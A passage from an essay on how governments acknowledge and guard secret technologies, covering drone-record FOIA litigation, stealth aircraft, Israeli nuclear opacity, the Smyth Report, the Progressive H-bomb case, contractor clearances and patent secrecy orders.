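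They also left open what the CIA would have to hand over, and the ACLU ended up getting little. The agency first gave a "no number, no list" response, in which an agency admits that records exist but refuses to count or describe them. It withdrew that response in 2014, after a federal appeals court in New York found in a parallel case that the government had officially identified the CIA as having an operational role in the killings. The ACLU then narrowed its request, and the CIA reported that it had twelve legal memoranda and thousands of intelligence products. It released one of the twelve, a Justice Department white paper, with parts blacked out.

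In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2015), Judge Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia let the CIA withhold its records on drone strikes, apart from one redacted paper. The ACLU had argued that legal analysis is not an intelligence method, but Collyer ruled that the analysis can be withheld if it pertains to one. She also found that the dates and places of the strikes and the numbers of dead could reveal the programme's scope, successes and limits. More than five years after its request, the ACLU had only the redacted paper and an admission that records existed.

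The government disclosed more voluntarily than this case forced it to. In May 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder told the Senate that American operations away from active battlefields had killed four US citizens since 2009, one of them deliberately. Obama said he had declassified the deaths to help public debate and to dismiss "some of the more outlandish claims".

Officials can learn from these cases to choose their words carefully. The CIA lost its right to refuse to confirm or deny partly because of a casual answer after a speech, whereas the NSA, which had made no official statement about Google, kept that right. The law therefore gives agencies a reason to confirm as little as possible and to brief friendly reporters deniably instead, since such briefings do not waive the right to refuse.

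### Programmes that officials may not mention

The US Defense Department decides in advance whether its staff may admit that a weapons project exists. It runs its most secret work as special access programmes, which restrict access more tightly than their classification level alone requires. The Federation of American Scientists describes three types of these programmes. Officials may admit that an acknowledged programme exists, although its details stay classified. The existence of an unacknowledged programme is classified, but the department must still report it to Congress. A waived programme is exempt from the normal reports, and only eight senior members of the congressional defence committees may be told about it.

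The Department of Defense reissued its governing directive, *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), in September 2024. The exemption for waived programmes comes from a statute, so the department can't alter it by directive. In practice, access has extended slightly beyond the eight people. The U.S. Air Force's policy directive *AFPD16-7* (2017) also gave access to the committees' staff directors and extended the same narrow access to the leaders of the intelligence committees.

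A government decides programme by programme whether to acknowledge its work, and one technology can be spread over several programmes. The United States could therefore acknowledge stealth technology in 1980 and keep a stealth aircraft secret for another eight years.

### Stealth, 1974 to 1988

Stealth aircraft are designed to reflect very little radar back to the receiver. *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (Westwick, 2021) dates the American stealth programme to 1974, when the Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set out to cut the distance at which Soviet radar could detect an aircraft by a factor of ten. Because the strength of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of distance, this required a radar cross-section, the measure of how large an aircraft appears on radar, 10,000 times smaller.

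Work on stealth began at Confidential, the lowest level of classification, and drew on published research. Under Pentagon rules at the time, research was generally supposed to stay unclassified unless it produced an unusually significant breakthrough, which may explain why the early concept studies had so little protection. In 1976, as the work picked up, the Pentagon made it a special access programme. Collier (2026), in *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth*, dates the start of tight secrecy to 1977 and writes that William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, insisted on it partly because the NSA urged him to. The two dates may refer to different steps in the same change.

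Westwick finds that the Soviet Union had learned of stealth by 1975, within a year of the first studies, by reading American trade magazines such as *Aviation Week*. The United States therefore imposed its strictest secrecy after its main adversary had heard the rumour. That secrecy could still conceal a great deal, including whether the idea worked.

In the summer of 1980 Congress was debating a new bomber, more people were learning about stealth, and in August several leaks appeared in the press and on television. On 22 August Harold Brown, the defence secretary, called a news conference. *Harold Brown's "Invisible" Aircraft* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2006) reprints much of what he said. Brown confirmed that the technology existed, that test aircraft had flown and that the Pentagon was developing several kinds of military aircraft with it, which he said existing air defences could not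 successfully intercept. He would not give details, including what the aircraft looked like, and expected to keep these secret only for "as long as we possibly can".

The acknowledgement came about ten weeks before a presidential election. Carter had cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, and Ronald Reagan was campaigning on the charge that Carter had let American defences decline. Critics accused the administration of giving away a military secret to help Carter's campaign. Brown answered that the leaks had left no choice, because denying that the programme existed was no longer "appropriate or credible".

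That answer is only partly convincing. The leaks were real, and Brown seems to have added little technical detail to them. But besides a false denial or an announcement, he had the option of declining to comment, as the government had done for years over the submarine. He also went well beyond confirming the reports when he called stealth "a formidable instrument of peace" and said that Americans could take tremendous pride in it. The election may help to explain this praise, although he probably spoke that week because of the leaks.

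Acknowledgement then stopped for some time. Lockheed's F-117, the first operational stealth aircraft, flew in 1981 and entered service in 1983, but the Pentagon did not disclose it until November 1988. Even Britain, the closest American ally, did not hear about it until late 1985. Northrop rolled out its B-2 bomber in the same month as the F-117 announcement, but Congress had already forced the release of some facts about it. Senator John Glenn warned Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, that hiding the bomber's cost was "eroding congressional support for the program", Collier recounts. After a 1986 letter from the House Armed Services Committee, Weinberger released some of the figures.

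The years of partial disclosure left outsiders badly informed. Westwick reports that published estimates of the B-2's radar cross-section ranged from 5 square metres down to 0.000001, a factor of five million. Because detection range varies with the fourth root of cross-section, the estimates implied ranges that differed by a factor of about 47. A radar that could detect the bomber at 200 kilometres on the highest estimate could detect it only within about four kilometres on the lowest. Such figures were almost useless to a Soviet planner, and Westwick thinks that the CIA did not entirely mind the leaks that produced them.

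### Reasons to speak and reasons to stay silent

Westwick argues that disclosure is useful mainly for deterrence. A weapon can't deter an adversary who has never heard of it, or as Reagan's science adviser put it, "there's no deterrence in a black program". But the Soviet Union had heard of stealth five years before Brown spoke. Soviet planners could still have learned something from his statement, because the trade press had reported a line of research and Brown said that it had worked in flight. Such a claim is easy to make, though, and a government that wanted to bluff would have said the same.

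Credibility and money are less dramatic motives but probably more common. If a spokesman denies what every specialist knows, people are less likely to believe the next denial. A programme that has grown from two prototypes to a fleet needs votes from legislators who have never had a briefing on it. Collier writes that only eight members of Congress knew about the stealth programmes, and they had to persuade their colleagues to fund something they could not describe. Politicians also get no public credit for a programme that stays secret. Sometimes an unrelated obligation forces the government to admit that a programme exists, as when a county tried to tax a spy ship.

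The case for official silence rests less on protecting technical detail than on the fact that an admission forces a foreign government to respond. Brent Scowcroft, President Ford's national security adviser, made this argument in a sworn statement that the judges in *Military Audit Project* quoted at length. Governments know that others spy on them and may even admit it unofficially, he said, but none could "tolerate the official acknowledgment by another government" that it had been the target of a particular operation. The U-2 flights over the Soviet Union provided a precedent. Soviet leaders had known about them for years and had mostly kept quiet, but in May 1960 President Eisenhower took responsibility for a U-2 spy plane that the Soviet Union had shot down, and the Paris summit collapsed within days.

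Scowcroft's argument is strongest when acknowledging a programme would embarrass another country. It fits a stolen submarine or a drone strike on foreign soil much better than it fits a new bomber. Other reasons for silence apply more widely. The CIA told the same court that companies would stop taking secret contracts if a records request could expose them, and the judges found this plausible even though the agency could not point to any harm to the firms it had already named. Officials also worry that confirming one fact will help outsiders work out others.

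### Israel's nuclear opacity

Israel has stayed officially silent about a technology for longer than almost any other state. It built a reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, with French help in the late 1950s. The United States publicly identified the site in December 1960, and David Ben-Gurion, the prime minister, told parliament that it was for peaceful purposes. Outside specialists have believed since about 1970 that Israel has nuclear weapons, and recent estimates put the number at around 90. Israel has neither confirmed nor denied having them. Israelis call this policy *amimut* (opacity or ambiguity).

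Israel's official formula, in use since the 1960s, is that it will not be the first country to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East. In November 1968 American officials pressed Yitzhak Rabin, then the Israeli ambassador in Washington, on what "introduce" meant. He took the view that a weapon that nobody had tested or advertised had not been introduced. By that definition, publicly acknowledging a weapon would be part of introducing it. Golda Meir and President Nixon seem to have reached an understanding in September 1969 that Israel would neither test nor declare a weapon and the United States would stop pressing it to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Neither government published a record of the conversation.

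Israel has kept the policy despite serious disclosures. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave the *Sunday Times* photographs and a detailed description of the plant. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he served 18 years in prison. In a 2006 television interview, Prime Minister Ehud Olmert appeared to include Israel in a list of nuclear powers, but his office quickly denied that he had meant this.

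Israel's experience suggests that a weapon can deter adversaries without being announced, as long as they believe it exists. Official silence relieves neighbouring governments of some of the pressure to answer with weapons of their own, which is Scowcroft's argument applied to an arsenal. It also helps the United States avoid an awkward conflict between its support for Israel and its policy against the spread of nuclear weapons. Much of the burden falls on Israelis, whose newspapers usually attribute information about the arsenal to "foreign reports" and who have never had a full public debate about how many weapons the country should hold or who should be able to order their use.

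Stealth aircraft were harder to leave unacknowledged than a nuclear arsenal, which can stay out of sight as long as its owner does not test it. Aircraft have to fly where people can see them, and the Pentagon wanted Congress to buy a large and expensive fleet. If secret technologies do become public in stages, some can evidently remain at the first stage, rumour, for more than half a century.

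## How can the details stay secret once the existence is admitted?

The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 revealed that an atomic bomb was possible and that the United States had built one. Six days later the War Department published a history of the project. Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist, had been writing it since 1944 for General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the army. The Smyth Report, as it soon became known, sold almost 127,000 copies in its first eight printings. The historian Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, knows of no other case in which a government published a history of a secret weapon within days of first using it.

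### Why Groves wanted a book

In the preface to the *Smyth Report*, Smyth (1945) justified publishing it on the grounds that citizens are responsible for national policy and can decide it wisely only if they are informed. But Groves wrote in the foreword that the book contained all the scientific information that could safely be released, and warned that anyone who disclosed or even obtained more without permission risked "severe penalties under the Espionage Act".

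Groves expected the report to protect the remaining secrets. About half a million people had worked on the project, and they needed to know what they could now talk about. They could discuss anything in the report, but had to assume that everything else was still secret. Wellerstein adds that Groves had learned during the war how badly a total ban can work. When Groves tried to stop the local press from printing anything about Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, reporters dug up a good deal on their own. Even a very limited official story, by contrast, tended to satisfy them.

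In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), Smyth called it curious that the people who wanted to tell the most and those who wanted to tell the least had both asked for the same book. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, at first could not see why the Americans would publish it. After talking to Groves, he agreed that a report might be necessary "to maintain security of the really essential facts".

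### The rule for what went in

Smyth recalled that the rule for what to include came as orders, and that Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, checked the final draft against them paragraph by paragraph. Neither the foreword nor the preface states the rule. The earliest written version that Wellerstein cites is a letter from Groves dated 21 May 1945.

Under the rule, an item had to help readers understand the project as a whole, or be of real scientific interest and use to American scientists. It also had to pass at least one of four further tests:

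- Competent scientists already generally knew it.
- They could deduce or guess it from what they already knew, combined with the fact that the project had succeeded.
- It had no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs.
- A group of 15 competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

The deduction test allows for what the government reveals simply by admitting that a programme worked. Before Hiroshima, a foreign physicist with an idea for making a bomb could not be sure that a bomb was possible. Afterwards, physicists could safely guess many of the details, so there was little point in hiding them. The editors worried about this test until the last moment, and on 31 July they changed "can be deduced" to "will surely be deduced".

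Under the test about the college laboratory, Groves was prepared to disclose anything a rival could find out with 15 person-years of work or less.

### What Smyth left out

The Smyth Report confirmed that the bomb existed, described its power and explained the physics at length. It revealed very little about design and even less about production.

Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, quotes a letter of April 1945 in which Smyth told J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, what the report had to omit. This included all discussion of ordnance work (the engineering of the weapon itself), the metallurgy and much of the chemistry, but there was "no objection to including the nuclear physics". Groves wanted the metallurgy and chemistry removed because an average scientist could not repeat the work without materials unavailable outside the project. Smyth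 admitted he was unsure how to apply this. The final report had two paragraphs on Hanford, which had consumed a fifth of the project's resources.

Readers could not easily see the gaps. The chapter on gaseous diffusion, one of the methods of enriching uranium, contains enough calculation to look complete to an untrained eye. But Wellerstein notes that it gives no hint of how engineers made the special barriers the method depends on, and much of that information is still classified. Smyth listed these barriers among the major secrets withheld, along with an effect that had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors from running. The first printing alluded to that effect in one sentence, which Groves had removed from the Princeton edition. The deletion must have drawn the attention of anyone who compared the two editions.

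Because physics was the easiest part to release, the report also gave many readers the idea that physicists had built the bomb mostly alone. The physics divisions had only about a fifth of the staff at Los Alamos in August 1944. Wellerstein calls the result misleading, though not false. *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, von Hippel's letter to Princeton's alumni magazine, rejects the stronger charge of misinformation because Groves had said openly what the report was for. That seems fair, but Groves admitted only that some things were missing and did not say where the gaps were.

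The boundary soon began to move. Scientists wanted more freedom to publish, and contractors wanted the army to release reports of their wartime work. *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a history from the US Energy Department's OSTI, describes how a committee under Tolman sorted the project's subjects into those to release at once, those whose release would serve the country's welfare and long-term security, and those to keep secret. By the end of 1946 reviewers had declassified about 500 documents. The general design of the Nagasaki bomb stayed officially secret until 1951, when a prosecution witness described it in open court at the trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, accused of spying for the Soviet Union. The Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over from the army, had approved the testimony.

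Smyth thought it impossible to estimate how much, if at all, his report had helped other countries build bombs. He guessed that neither the report nor Soviet espionage had mattered much compared with knowing the basic principles and being certain that a bomb would work. As the report's author, he was not the best judge of this, but he had one good piece of evidence in the hydrogen bomb, which the Soviet Union built quickly even though the United States had released no official information on it.

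### "All data"

Groves's threat was aimed at people connected with the project and anyone who asked them for more details. The Atomic Energy Act also covered people who had no connection with the project. Its definition of Restricted Data begins with "all data", and since 1954 has listed the design of atomic weapons as well as their manufacture and use. The only exception is for data that the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category.

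The born-secret doctrine rests on the word "all", since Congress made no exception for what a private citizen works out alone. The Act does not state that Restricted Data is classified. Quist points out that this is only implied by the provisions for declassifying it. The Act makes it a crime to disclose such data with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, and the government can ask a court to stop someone who is about to do so. The government has seldom applied the doctrine to private work, most recently in 2001 according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

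### A secret before there was anything to hide

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set off the fusion of light atomic nuclei, and can be hundreds of times more powerful than the bombs dropped on Japan. Wellerstein's *From classified to commonplace* recounts how its "secret" became famous before it existed. When Americans debated in 1950 whether to build the weapon, scientists under a gag order on technical matters kept telling audiences that secrecy prevented them from saying more, so the audiences concluded that there was a secret. Nobody had a workable design until early 1951, when Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller found one. By then the Atomic Energy Commission had persuaded *Scientific American* to burn 3,000 copies of an issue containing an article on the subject by the physicist Hans Bethe.

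For more than twenty years almost everyone, including the press, accepted that the design of the hydrogen bomb should stay secret. In 1974, three years after the *New York Times* won the right to print the Pentagon Papers, a leaked history of the Vietnam War, a *Times* executive told Congress that he had "no difficulty whatsoever" with the hydrogen bomb as an example of something the government could protect.

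In 1976 Herbert York, a former head of the Livermore weapons laboratory, published a book that blamed secrecy for preventing a real debate about the bomb, but he declined to reveal the "one truly central technological fact" behind it. Howard Morland, a young journalist without an extensive scientific background, thought that this undermined York's argument and set out to find the missing fact. Morland (2005) later described his motive as that of "a nuclear weapons abolitionist, for practical as well as moral reasons".

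Morland spent two years on the search, reading whatever was publicly available, including children's encyclopedias, talking to former laboratory employees, and trying out ideas on physicists who had no classified information. In October 1978 Morland got Congressman Ronald Dellums to send the Energy Department questions about plutonium production, and the department classified the questions.

### The government sues a magazine

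*The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, planned to print Morland's article in 1979. The government sued to stop publication, and in March Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which would last until a full trial.

Government lawyers suspected that Morland had seen classified material, and said that the core of the article had never appeared in print. According to *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), they also argued that the government could classify even public information if, when "drawn together, synthesized and collated", it threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm.

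The experts disagreed about whether the published pieces already implied the whole. Bethe swore that the public literature did not reveal the concepts in the article. *The United States vs. The Progressive* quotes one expert's sworn statement that the public material "does not compel the derivation" of all the essential principles, and cites another's that the article contained nothing a reader could not work out from well-known physics. Morland and the editors had refused security clearances, which would have limited what they could publish, so the judge held part of the hearing without them. Their lawyers accepted clearances and could not tell them what was said in that part.

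Warren did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb also requires a large, sophisticated industry and a group of able scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. He cited French physicists in the late 1930s who left an elementary step out of their account of the chain reaction, an oversight that went unnoticed for about a year. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test, which suggested to him that the idea was harder to find than the magazine claimed.

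The judge based his decision on the difference between the two possible mistakes. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage the freedom of the press, but a later court could put that right, whereas wrongly allowing it might help to bring about a nuclear war. This reasoning is hard to resist once one accepts even a small chance that the article might cause a catastrophe. That is its weakness, because it would justify stopping almost any publication about nuclear weapons that an official described as dangerous.

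Warren would have preferred a settlement. The Federation of American Scientists had proposed mediation by two scientists and two media representatives, led by a jurist. The government agreed, but the magazine refused.

### How the case ended

The injunction did not stop other people from researching thermonuclear weapons. In a talk that MPR (1979) recorded, Erwin Knoll, the editor of *The Progressive*, said that Joe Manning, a reporter for the *Milwaukee Sentinel*, had spent a week in public libraries and published an article on the subject without any contact with the magazine. Knoll could not say how close Manning had come to the secret, because the injunction forbade him to confirm or deny what others had published.

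The government also made its own position worse. It accidentally released classified material during the case, which cast doubt on its ability to keep the secret. Morland's article had been one amateur's guess until the government sued in March 1979. By suing, it showed every foreign intelligence service that the Energy Department thought enough of the article was right to justify going to court.

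The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit heard the case on 13 September 1979. Three days later a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter in which another amateur, Charles Hansen, gave a different account of the secret. The government then declared the case moot, meaning that the court had nothing left to decide. Wellerstein thinks the government backed down because it might have lost. *The Progressive* wanted a ruling and, according to its own account in *Wrestling with Leviathan*, resisted requests to drop the case and to keep some of the legal papers secret for ever. The court dismissed the appeal on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and the article appeared in the November issue.

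No higher court therefore decided whether the government can classify what a private person has put together from public sources, or whether the born-secret doctrine is compatible with the constitutional right to free speech. Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for judges. It does not bind them, because it was a trial judge's preliminary ruling. The government kept the doctrine after nearly having to defend it on appeal, and has had good reason not to test it again.

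### Can harmless pieces add up to a secret?

The government's claim about public information is a strong version of what lawyers call the mosaic theory. The ordinary version lets an agency withhold a harmless-looking fact from its own files because an adversary could combine it with others. The Supreme Court accepted this kind of argument in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), which allowed the CIA to withhold apparently innocuous details that might help someone identify an intelligence source.

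This argument clearly has some merit. JUMPSEAT's missing launch dates are dull by themselves, but outsiders could use them to identify which objects in orbit were spy satellites. Warren mentioned the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from photographs in *Life* magazine. The photographs and the physics were public, but the answer was not obvious until someone with Taylor's skill put them together.

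The theory has no natural limit. If an agency has released 1,000 facts about a programme, they form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, too many for any reviewer to check. An official responsible for every dangerous combination therefore has a reason to withhold any further fact, and that reason grows stronger as more becomes public. Outsiders can't easily challenge the decision, because only the agency knows what the combined facts would reveal.

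The version used against Morland has a further problem: the government was trying to restrain his reasoning rather than protect a document it held. If one journalist could assemble the pieces, a foreign weapons laboratory surely could. Warren replied, correctly, that publication saves others the time and judgement needed to assemble them, but any good textbook does the same for its readers.

The requirement of immediate, direct and irreparable harm should have set a limit, but Warren found it satisfied by a long chain of possibilities, in which a country with the necessary industry would read the article, build a bomb sooner than it otherwise would have, and perhaps use it. Groves's rule of 1945 may have been better, because it was based on how much work a competent rival would need. Morland's two years fall well within an allowance of 15 person-years, even with a generous addition for the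 physicists who helped.

### Blueprints and titanium

Wellerstein concludes from the case that information was never the main obstacle to building a hydrogen bomb. A country also needed materials, experience with fission weapons, trained people and a large nuclear industry, and one that had all these could probably find the idea for itself. No country, with the possible exception of Israel, acquired its first hydrogen bomb between the publication of Morland's article and the end of the Cold War. Morland described reporters' reaction as "polite uninterest" when he presented the secret to them.

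The Livermore laboratory tested part of this argument in the 1960s. It paid three physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a fission bomb using only unclassified information. After about three person-years of work, they had a design on paper that the laboratory's experts apparently judged credible, but they had no nuclear material or factory to build it.

Much of the knowledge in a factory is tacit, meaning practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, so a spy cannot simply photograph it. Kelly Johnson, who founded Lockheed's advanced aircraft division, said the Soviet Union could not copy the SR-71, a very fast spy plane, even if someone gave it the blueprints. According to Westwick, Johnson thought Soviet industry did not know how to cut, shape and weld titanium. Westwick finds the same difficulty in stealth aircraft, whose radar-absorbing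 coatings behaved differently as temperature, pressure and humidity changed. Lockheed and Northrop dealt with such problems by putting designers and production workers in the same building, where they could talk all day.

Johnson was not a neutral judge of Lockheed's workforce, and nobody tested his claim. The Soviet Union was a major producer of titanium, and by the end of the 1960s it had launched submarines with welded titanium hulls. Working with thick submarine plates is different from working with thin aircraft skin, so Johnson may still have been right about the SR-71. But a country with that much experience of titanium would probably have learned eventually. The need for tacit knowledge seems to slow a large industrial power by some years and to stop a small or poor country for much longer.

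Secrecy can also protect a technology that takes skill to use. Groves guarded production most carefully, including facts that a skilled team could use at once. The effect that nearly stopped the Hanford reactors can be described in one sentence. Knowing about it would have been useless to a country with no reactor programme but extremely valuable to one about to switch on its first reactor. Warren's point about dead ends applies here too. Information is most valuable to those who already have nearly everything else, and they are often the rivals a government worries about most.

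Which details matter also depends on the rival. Wellerstein observes that after the 11 September 2001 attacks, American officials worried less about compact modern warheads, which no terrorist group could build, and more about crude weapons from the 1940s. Information that had seemed too old to have strategic value began to look dangerous again.

### When the copy works at once

The argument from skill and industry fails when the secret is a file or formula that works as soon as someone copies it. For example, the key to the suspected NSA backdoor in Dual_EC, a random number generator, is a number of fewer than 80 digits, which a thief could copy by hand. Designing the backdoor might have taken specialists, but using it takes only that number, an ordinary computer, a published method and some intercepted traffic.

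An aircraft's design and production are separate secrets, so a spy who steals the drawings still has to build a factory. Finished software can be copied exactly, and the owner may not notice the theft because they still have the original. An owner who does notice can replace a stolen encryption key, but cannot make a stolen program or formula secret again.

A government deciding how much it can safely admit about a technology has to consider what a thief would still need after copying the secret, and how many people already have those things. Someone who copied the SR-71's secrets would still have needed a titanium workshop and years of practice. The weights of a large AI model (the numbers that training produces) work immediately, but only on a good deal of expensive hardware. A cryptographic key is among the most portable secrets, because a thief needs only a laptop to use it.

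## What permits a company to work with technology that is still classified?

Private companies such as Lockheed and Northrop build most secret American technology. A company that wants such work needs several permissions, which cover different things and come from different officials. For example, a hypothetical firm of thirty people in Ohio makes ceramic coatings for furnaces. One of its chemists notices that a coating absorbs radar unusually well, and the owners want to develop it for the Air Force.

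### A sponsor and a clearance

The firm first needs a facility clearance, the government's decision that a company may have access to classified information up to a given level. It cannot apply for one itself. The current rule, eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, requires sponsorship by a government agency or a company that already has a clearance. The firm must need the information to meet a legitimate requirement of the US government or a foreign one. An agency can sponsor a firm before awarding a contract, so a newcomer can in principle read a classified invitation to bid.

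The firm must be an American legal entity with premises in the United States and a record of honest dealing. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official who watches for insider threats (employees who might leak or steal) all need personal clearances. Other employees need them only if they will see classified material. A cleared firm needs further approval to keep classified papers on its premises, and without it employees have to read them elsewhere.

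An agency can also request a limited clearance for one narrow contract if it explains the compelling need and formally accepts the risk. A firm may not use any clearance in its advertising.

### Foreign owners

If a foreign company owns a large share of the firm, the government asks whether that owner could gain access to the secrets or influence how the firm handles them. It can refuse a clearance on these grounds, but it often accepts safeguards instead. Under a special security agreement, for example, the foreign owner is still represented on the board, while American directors with clearances oversee the classified work.

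The most sensitive categories, which include Top Secret information, special access programmes and Restricted Data (the legal category for nuclear information), are harder to access. A foreign-owned firm working under a special security agreement has generally needed a finding that its access would serve the national interest. The Information Security Oversight Office explained that, for Restricted Data and some cryptographic and intelligence material, the firm also had to wait for the agency in charge of the information to agree.

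These ownership checks may soon reach far beyond classified work. On 7 May 2026 the Pentagon proposed extending them to many unclassified contracts, a change that the law firm McGuireWoods (2026) called dramatic. According to Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, the proposal covers contracts worth more than $5 million, with some exceptions, and would affect over 37,000 companies, nearly twenty times as many as before. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs expected a final rule later in the year but noted that the proposal did not specify which safeguards the Pentagon would accept from companies without a clearance.

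### The contract, the inspectors and the export licence

A firm's right to particular classified information comes from its contract, not its clearance. The contract grants this right through a form called the DD 254, which sets out what classified information the work involves and how the firm must protect it. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on a recruitment company's blog, lists this form among the papers an agency must supply when it sponsors a firm, even before the contract is awarded. The firm's employees carry existing classification markings over into whatever they write and do not decide for themselves what is secret.

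The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency inspects cleared companies for the Pentagon and many other departments. If it finds serious problems, it can invalidate a company's clearance, which stops the company from winning new classified contracts, although it may finish existing ones if the customer agrees. The agency can also revoke the clearance, and the company must then return or dispose of all its classified material. A company that has done nothing wrong can also lose its clearance if it no longer has a contract that requires one.

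The company needs another permission to sell the coating abroad. The State Department licenses exports of items on the US Munitions List, and the Commerce Department controls many dual-use goods, including some thermal cameras. Export controls apply to much unclassified technology, and they cover knowledge as well as goods. Under the eCFR's definitions for cleared contractors, a company provides a "defense service" if it helps a foreign person design, make or repair a listed item, "whether in the United States or abroad". The Ohio firm could therefore need a licence to explain its coating to a foreign engineer in its own laboratory.

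These arrangements suit a firm that wants to sell to the government, but they are much less useful to one that wants to put a classified military coating on commercial furnaces. The clearance depends on a government requirement, and the contract limits what the firm may do with what it learns. The United States created a way around this problem for nuclear energy in the 1950s.

### How industry got access to nuclear secrets

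The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a near-monopoly on atomic energy. The new Atomic Energy Commission owned the country's fissionable material and the plants that produced it, and a private company could generally see Restricted Data only if it needed the data for defence work. The commission loosened this restriction slightly in 1951, when it began signing agreements that let companies join study groups on nuclear power. Quist counts eighteen such groups by December 1954.

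Congress replaced the 1946 Act in August 1954, largely because commercial reactors were impossible without industry's help. Private companies could now own and run reactors under licence, although the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964. The new Act barely changed the definition of Restricted Data, and information that met it was still born secret. But the Act told the commission to encourage the spread of information for the sake of "industrial progress", a phrase missing from the earlier Act, and it eased the test for declassification. The commission could previously release only what it could publish without "adversely affecting" national security. It could now release whatever posed no "undue risk", which let it weigh a small danger against a benefit.

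However, the Act did not expressly allow companies to see Restricted Data for commercial purposes, so the commission used its own administrative powers to give them access. Under the Access Permit Program, which began on 20 April 1955, a permit holder could obtain secret data on the civil uses of atomic energy "for use in his business, trade or profession". The commission also introduced a lesser clearance, called L, for people who needed only Confidential nuclear information. Full access still required a Q clearance.

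With the permits, a company no longer had to work for the government to study classified reactor technology. It could do so in the hope of making money, while the technology stayed classified for everyone else. This is the clearest early case of restricted production for customers outside the original programme. It came almost ten years after the government acknowledged that programme, as the three-stage hypothesis predicts.

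The commission could still ask companies with access permits to stop their work, as it did in the mid-to-late 1960s with four companies privately researching uranium enrichment by gas centrifuge. All four complied. Working without government data would not have removed this risk under the born-secret doctrine. Quist notes that someone without a clearance could create Restricted Data and then not be allowed to possess it. Since 1998, classifying privately created information as Restricted Data has required a personal, written decision by the energy secretary or deputy secretary. The first such decision, in June 2001, concerned the laser enrichment process SILEX.

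### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Ohio firm may become subject to government secrecy just by applying for a patent, even if it never seeks a classified contract. A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing how the invention works. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can stop the publication and withhold the patent.

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screens every patent application. When its commissioner thinks that disclosure might harm national security, defence agencies may inspect the application. If one of them concludes that disclosure would do harm, the commissioner must issue a secrecy order. Examiners with clearances still assess the invention, but the process stops before the office grants a patent.

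A secrecy order covers the invention as well as the patent application, so the firm cannot publish a description elsewhere. USPTO's *Secrecy Orders* (2022), a chapter of the office's manual, tells owners to warn any American in the United States who has already learned of the invention. If a foreigner has learned of it, the owners must report that person to the office without mentioning the order to them. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, deliberately breaking an order can bring two years in prison. An inventor also needs a licence to file in another country before filing at home or within six months afterwards, so filing abroad first does not avoid the system.

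USPTO's *The Secrecy Order Program in the United States Patent & Trademark Office* (1991) explains what each of the three types of secrecy order means for a business. The table also gives the number of new orders of each type that the Defense Department requested in fiscal 2024, which ended in September 2024. These are the patent office's figures, published in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

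| Type | What it covers | What the owner may do | New in fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unclassified technology under export control | Make and sell it at home, and abroad with any export licence required, after telling everyone involved about the order | 145 |
| 2 | Classified or classifiable technology whose owner has a security agreement with the Pentagon | Handle and share it under the normal rules for classified information | 103 |
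| 3 | Other sensitive technology, including classifiable inventions whose owner has no such agreement | Disclose it to nobody new without the commissioner's written consent, though a permit often relaxes this | 102 |

An order lasts one year, and the commissioner renews it if the agency affirms that the national interest still requires it. During a war or declared emergency, however, orders stay in force until some months after it ends. President Truman declared an emergency in 1950 that remained legally in effect until 1978, so annual renewal was hardly used in the law's first 25 years.

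The annual review seems to free few inventions. Agencies lifted 40 of more than 6,000 orders in fiscal 2024. Owners can petition to have an order removed, but the patent office forwards each petition to the defence agency for a decision. Owners can then appeal to the secretary of commerce. USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) predicts about five such petitions a year, along with twenty requests to disclose an invention or modify an order. Many owners developed their inventions with government money and may have little reason to object, though the low number of petitions does not prove that owners are content.

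### Compensation

An inventor can claim compensation for the damage an order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. The claim goes first to the agency that asked for the order. If the two sides cannot agree, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor may have to sue for the rest. This is not an automatic loss of a quarter of the invention's value, although critics often describe it as one.

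Proving the loss is probably the larger obstacle, since an inventor who could not show a product to customers has no sales to use as evidence. The law is also unclear. In *Constant v. United States* (1980), Judge Davis of the Court of Claims called the compensation section "somewhat baffling" when considering whether an inventor could sue if the government had lifted the order before it delayed the patent. Some claims do succeed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* records that the inventors Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic sued the Air Force in 2014 and settled for $63,000 the following year.

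### How many orders there are

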